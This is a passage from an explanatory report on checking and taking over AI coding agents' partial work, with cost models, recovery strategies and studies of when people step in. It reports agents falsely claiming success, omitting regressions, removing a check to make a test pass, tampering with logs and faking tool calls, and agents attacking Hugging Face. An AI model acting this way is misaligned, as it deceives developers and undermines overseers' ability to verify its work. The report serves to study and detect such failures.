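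Agents' reports seem to be more reliable when they admit failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build or modify other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A developer with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

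Training may encourage these claims. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the newer GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs, but the experiment does not show why.

There is less evidence about side effects that agents fail to mention. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) but left them out of its report. Yang and colleagues started from the claims in each report, so their method cannot find changes the report omits, and their 37% does not estimate how many reports are complete.

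### When the stated reasons are wrong

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions because a log of the actions leaves out the reasons. Many AI companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so the only explanation a developer has may be a sentence in the agent's final report.

Seeing all of an agent's reasoning would not settle why it made a change. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning omitted what had determined their answers. An agent might explain that it removed the date check as a temporary workaround when it had been trying to make a test pass. Both explanations could be true, since the workaround may have been a way to pass the test.

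Agents can also overstate how certain an explanation is when they pass it on. In the missing-sound case that Yang and colleagues describe, a helper agent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any sound, and the main agent reported this as fact. The replacement code built successfully, but that showed only that it could be compiled. A successor who believed the explanation could spend hours working around a component that was never at fault.

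A developer deciding whether to restore the date check needs to know what the program does with and without it, but not necessarily why the agent removed it. They can put the check back, run the tests, and try a booking it should reject. This is more reliable than asking the agent to explain itself again, because the agent may give another plausible answer.

### How a false report can be worse than none

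A developer who receives no report knows they have to investigate, but a confident false report removes the reason to look. An autopilot that holds the wings level can hide a growing fault from its crew in much the same way. If the agent wrongly reports that it has converted all the old bookings, the developer may update the invoice module without checking them first and make the unconverted ones unreadable.

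The balance depends on how much time a true report saves and how much a false one costs. Suppose a report is false with probability *q*, saves *S* hours when it is true and costs *L* hours when it is false. A developer who trusts every report without checking is better off than one who receives no reports only if

(1 − *q*)*S* > *qL*

If 37% of reports are false (*q* = 0.37), relying on them saves time overall only if the average false report wastes less than about 1.7 times the hours that the average true one saves. A quick check that catches four out of five false reports raises that limit to about 8.5 times, before counting the time for the check. These figures are only an illustration, because the 37% includes trivial errors such as miscounted files as well as false claims of success. The loss from a serious error, such as lost customer data, could exceed either limit.

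An error also takes more work to correct if nobody notices it early. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. Those users still had access to the agent and its log. A developer who discovers the problem months later may have neither, and by then other changes may depend on the false claim.

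No study here planted false statements in handover reports to see whether successors did worse than successors who had no report. KC and Budathoki found cases where a successor trusted the first agent's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach. Ganz and colleagues also showed that a summary can do harm, but they did not deliberately make their summaries false.

### Checking a report with tests, diffs and logs

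Tests, diffs and logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, but each of them leaves gaps.

| Claim in the report | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass. | Run them on a fresh copy of the repository. | Behaviour that no test covers, such as the reminder emails |
| Only the date handling changed. | Read the diff and the list of new files. | Changes outside the repository, such as the converted database |
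| The fix is live. | Compare the running version with the one that contains the fix. | Whether the fix works |
| The agent reviewed every file. | Look in the log for the files it opened. | Whether it read them thoroughly or understood them |

A fresh copy matters because the agent's own machine may contain the new date library or a leftover file that the tests depend on. Tests that pass there could fail on other machines.

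A log is independent only if the agent cannot change it. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some agents expected a grader to inspect their records and tested ways to tamper with them. In a report cited by Smyth and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log and store it where the agent has no access. Even when the log is accurate, *AgentSWE* notes that an entry for a completed action does not show that the files ended up in the intended state.

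Another AI model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent had not separately confirmed that the file existed.

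The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and Yang and colleagues have not tested whether its warnings help developers make better decisions. They suggest that agents should also write claims that are easier to check. For each result, the agent would name the version it tested, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything it had not checked. For example, the agent could report that it converted 200 copied bookings with version 3 of the library, instead of reporting that the date conversion works. It would also give the log entry and say that it had not tried bookings without a time zone.

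## When to continue, start again or return the task to the system

After checking the agent's report, a developer can continue from its partial work, discard it and start again, or return the task to the agent with new instructions. Starting again is sometimes quicker even when the work is nearly finished, because understanding it would take longer than redoing it.

### A simple cost comparison

A developer who continues has to understand the partial work (which takes time *U*) and then do the remaining work (*R*). They also risk inheriting an error they fail to notice. If the chance of this is *q* and the error would later cost *E*, the expected loss is *qE*. Starting again costs *S*. Continuing is cheaper when

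*U* + *R* + *qE* < *S*

Suppose the developer could change the booking program's date format from scratch in 60 minutes or finish the agent's work in 30. Suppose also that an error inherited from the agent would take 60 minutes to find and repair.

| Situation | *U* (minutes) | *q* | Cost of continuing (minutes) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is good. | 10 | 20% | 52 | Continue |
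| The history is missing. | 25 | 20% | 67 | Start again |
| The agent made changes the developer doesn't know about. | 10 | 40% | 64 | Start again |
| Both | 25 | 40% | 79 | Start again |

The third situation is the easiest to misjudge. A developer who doesn't know about the converted test database finishes reading in ten minutes and feels ready to continue. Hidden work has raised *q* but not *U*, so the developer has no sign that continuing has become the worse choice.

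The condition is equivalent to *U* + *qE* < *S* − *R*. The right-hand side is the time the finished work saves, here 30 minutes. The agent's working time does not appear in the condition, so a developer has no reason to keep a result just because the agent spent hours on it.

Checking the work increases *U* but lowers *q*. With *E* at 60 minutes, an extra minute of checking saves more time than it takes if it lowers *q* by more than 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points. If the developer could lower *q* from 40% to 20% by spending three minutes running the tests on a fresh copy, they would reduce expected repair time by 12 minutes.

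Starting again does not always avoid the agent's mistakes. The developer still has to find out that the agent changed the test database, and then restore it. If that takes 15 minutes, *S* rises to 75 and continuing takes less time even when *U* is 25. *S* is also higher for a developer who has lost the skill to do the task alone, or never had it.

Developers also have to guess *U* before they start reading. A developer might expect to need 10 minutes, then discover after 10 that they need another 15. Continuing would then take 15 + 30 + 12 = 57 minutes and starting again would take 60, so they should continue, although starting again at the outset would have been faster. If they keep underestimating *U*, the same reasoning can keep them reading indefinitely, so someone who has misjudged it twice should probably doubt their third estimate.

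### How evaluators and economists count repair

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used 220 of these tasks to estimate how much time a professional could save by letting a model try first. If the result is not good enough, the professional does the whole task. The expected time is

*M* + *V* + (1 − *w*)*H*

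where *M* is the model's working time, *V* the time to review its result and *H* the time a professional needs to do the task. The win rate *w* is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to a professional's. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *V* was 109.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and took about 4.5 minutes per task. Adding 109 minutes for review and 404 minutes for redoing the work in the other 61% of cases gives an expected time of 360 minutes, 11% less than working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the same method took 464 minutes, an hour longer than working alone. A model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if its win rate exceeds (4.5 + 109)/404, or about 28%. Even if its work always passed, the professional would still have to review it, so they could work at most about 3.6 times as fast as they would alone.

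This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that rejected work is worthless and the professional always starts again. When other experts examined the GPT-5 results that had lost, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and judged 23% to be better than the professional's version. Most often, they judged the result acceptable but weaker. If a professional could repair each rejected result by spending 60 minutes understanding it and 202 minutes finishing it, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 273.

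The calculation is also too optimistic because it has no equivalent of *qE*. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It has no separate term for the time needed to take over the work either. The 109 minutes of review are enough to decide whether a result is acceptable, but someone who wanted to continue from it might need longer.

Economists have a different way of counting. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps that a person or an AI system can perform. Several AI steps in a row form a *chain*, and the person checks only the last one. If the check takes time *t* and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the person's expected time is

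*t* / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

because the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

In their example, a person needs 25 units of time for the first step and 6 for the second. If each step is considered separately, the first two take less time when a person does them, and the third takes less time with AI, at 4.4 units including checks. The total is 35.4 units. But if the AI does all three steps, with success rates of 95%, 30% and 90%, and each final check takes 4 units, the total is 4/0.2565, or 15.6 units. Giving the AI the second step saves time overall, even though the AI usually fails at it, because the person no longer has to do the long first step.

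The chain in this example fails about three times out of four, so the person needs 3.9 attempts on average. The model leaves out any value in the partial work from a failed attempt, and any effort needed to understand it, because the person never takes over. If investigating each failure took the person another 6.8 units, the chain would have no advantage.

The model also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. This is reasonable when an AI system makes random errors, but less so for the booking program, because every attempt will encounter old bookings without a time zone until someone decides what to do about them.

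Demirer and colleagues include a cost for handovers between human workers, which they expect to be lower at a natural break, such as a finished design, than partway through the work. They include no such cost when an AI system returns a task to a person. Leaving steps unchecked saves time when a chain succeeds, but a person would have to reconstruct those steps after a handback.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about partial work. In *Magentic-UI*, which describes a Microsoft research prototype for working with agents, they argue that imperfect agents can still be useful because many of them can make partial progress at once, leaving tasks that are easier for a person to complete. They recognise that the main limit is people's ability to oversee the agents. In the earlier illustration, each handback with a good report saves the developer 8 minutes, but if keeping track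 of several agents pushes *U* above 18 minutes, the developer would be better off ignoring their work.

### Restarting or resuming after a failure

Agents face a similar choice when a tool or a call to the model fails. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, interrupted agents on 30 tasks that the main model, a version of Qwen, normally completed reliably. Each run had one temporary failure, either at the second call or about 70% of the way through. The agent then recovered in one of four ways:

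- *Restart* began the task again and reset the tools.
- *Resume* continued from the point of failure with an error notice.
- *Grounded resume* also told the agent what state the tools were in.
- *Rollback* returned to the start of the user request that the failure had interrupted.

The researchers divided the energy used by all runs, including failed ones, by the number of correct results. The table uses one type of late failure to show why this matters.

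| Recovery after a late tool error | Correct runs out of 30 | Energy per run (joules) | Energy per correct result (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 | 1,711 | 1,833 |
| Resume | 24 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
| Grounded resume | 26 | 1,337 | 1,543 |
| Rollback | 27 | 1,295 | 1,439 |

Resuming used the least energy per run, but it failed often enough that rollback was cheaper per correct result.

Across all failure types, restarting used 22% less energy per correct result than resuming after early failures (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%). Resuming used 24% less than restarting after late ones (10% to 36%). Let *W* be the energy already spent, *F* the energy of a full run, and *X* any extra energy that resuming needs beyond the unfinished work. A restarted task uses *W* + *F* in total and a resumed one uses *F* + *X*, so restarting is cheaper when

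(*W* + *F*) / *p*(restart) < (*F* + *X*) / *p*(resume)

where each *p* is the chance of a correct result. After early failures, agents had spent only 160 to 270 joules, and restarting produced 112 correct results out of 120, compared with 91 for resuming. After late failures they had spent 670 to 760 joules, too much for the higher success rate of restarting to make up for.

This resembles the comparison for people. *W* is like the time that finished work saves, *X* is like the effort of understanding that work, and the lower success rate of resuming is like the risk of inherited errors. A smaller test also supports the idea that starting again is better when errors are hidden. When a tool accepted a wrong early step without reporting an error, agents that resumed completed 3 of 13 tasks and agents that restarted completed 12 of 13. However, the two groups of tasks differed because the researchers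 excluded runs in which the agent corrected itself.

The resemblance is only an analogy. Agents that resumed were continuing their own work, with the full conversation available, rather than taking over someone else's. The failures cleared by themselves, whereas an agent that hands a task back to a person has often met an obstacle that will still be there. An agent that restarts forgets its first attempt, but a developer who reads the partial work before discarding it has learned something that should make the second attempt faster. Finally, joules do not measure the attention a person needs to take over a task, because a person cannot reread a long conversation in seconds as an agent can.

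Even between agents, the result depended on the model. Restarting succeeded more often after early failures with every model tested, but with Mistral the gain after early tool failures was too small to justify the extra energy.

Rollback may be the most useful idea to borrow. It had the lowest energy per correct result after both early and late tool failures on the main model. If a framework applied one method to every failure, rollback would use on average 6.5% more energy than the best method for each failure, compared with 15.2% for resuming and 18.7% for restarting. A developer could return to the last version whose tests passed, keep the work up to that point and redo the rest. This works only for changes they can reverse.

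### When users step in and whether they give control back

People sometimes take over before an agent stops. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks, such as finding a flight or a used car. The agent highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the person could pause it and take control at any time.

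On the ten standard tasks that everyone attempted, the person performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps and was in control for 24 of the 117 seconds. On tasks they had chosen themselves, people performed 0.9 of 7.0 steps. They stepped in to correct mistakes and break loops, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to handle things the agent could not, such as awkward menus. Some also stepped in before the agent could do something irreversible.

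Guo and colleagues divided the participants into four groups.

| Group | When they stepped in | What they did with control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Tended to keep it and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Returned it some of the time |
| Hands-off | Almost never | Left the agent to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently returned it |

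The cost of returning a task may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a person needs time *B* to brief the agent and *V* to check its next result, and could finish the task alone in time *C*. If a failed attempt leaves the task no worse than before, returning it saves time when

*p* × *C* > *B* + *V*

where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds. If briefing and checking take 15 minutes and the developer could finish alone in 52, the agent needs a success rate of only about 29%. If just ten minutes of work remain, returning the task cannot save time even if the agent is certain to succeed. People who step in late therefore have a good reason to keep control.

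An agent's chance of finishing a returned task depends on why it stopped. A one-line answer may be enough if it needed to know which time zone to use, but a third attempt is unlikely to succeed if the first two failed for reasons nobody understands.

Time and effort probably don't fully explain these choices, because people behaved consistently across tasks, which suggests that habit or temperament matters too. The groups were small, and the tasks took only about two minutes on pages the person could see. Participants could attempt each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so some of the worst attempts may be missing from the data.

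It is hard to predict when someone will want to step in. After training on these recordings, the best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same score as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The model recognised about 22% of the moments when people did step in. Guo and colleagues then built a web agent that asked for help only at predicted moments, and 16 users rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the original. Some of the increase in ratings may have come from fewer interruptions.

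A person can also take back part of a task while the agent does the rest. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 12 professional designers share a digital canvas with an agent. In about a third of 255 exchanges, the designers worked at the same time as the agent. Some completed parts it had not reached yet, while others copied an unfinished design and developed the copy themselves.

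An earlier version of the agent had sometimes misread or undone the designers' edits, which discouraged them from stepping in at all. The effort of returning work therefore includes making sure that the agent accounts for what the person changed. A developer who repairs the invoice module by hand and doesn't tell the agent could find that it has restored the old version.

### How often to check

A user who frequently checks an agent's work spends a lot of attention on steps that are fine. If the user waits until the agent stops, there is more to understand, and an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven of eight people in a preliminary study disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

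A rough calculation shows why the best interval lies in between. Suppose each check costs *c* minutes, each step has a small chance *e* of going wrong, and every step that a person must review and redo costs *d* minutes. With a check every *k* steps, a mistake spoils about half an interval on average, so the extra time per step is roughly

*c*/*k* + *e* × *d* × *k*/2

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/(*ed*)). Panigrahy and colleagues note that classical models of computer failures use a similar trade-off to calculate how often a program should save its state.

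A 30-step task might have one minute of work per step, one-minute checks and a 2% chance of error at each step. If *d*, the time needed to review and redo each step, is one minute, the best interval between checks is ten steps. Checking at that interval adds about 6 minutes, compared with about 10 for checking only at the end and about 30 for checking every step. If poor records double *d*, the best interval shrinks to seven steps, so work that is harder to understand needs more frequent checks.

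Zhou and colleagues tested a more detailed model of this kind, based on how people confirm a result, diagnose an error, correct it and redo the later steps. Forty-eight people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

These calculations treat every check as equally careful, but approval fatigue could make very frequent checks catch fewer errors than the formula assumes.

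Developers seem to want something like the intermediate interval. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code. A milestone is also likely to be the kind of natural break that Demirer and colleagues describe. When an agent has converted all the old bookings and the tests pass, it can report that in a sentence, but partway through the conversion it would also have to explain which bookings it had changed.

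Some of this effort can come before the work starts. In Magentic-UI, the user and the agent agree on an editable plan, and the interface then shows which steps are complete. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to reduce later interruptions and the need for close monitoring. If the agent stops, the user can also compare the partial work with the plan, though this helps less if the agent has departed from it.

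Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, Hedwig, that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to check in. They tested it on two small programming tasks with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, another AI model classified 4 of the 11 file changes as needing a check-in. Hedwig checked in about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written rules, checked in about only two of the four. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still checked in four times and Claude Code never did.

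Shukla and colleagues consider a missed check-in worse than an unnecessary one, which they estimate takes about two seconds. A developer who spends two seconds on a change may have time to click "approve" but will hardly understand it. If the agent later stops halfway, the developer will still have to read most of its work, despite having approved it at every milestone.
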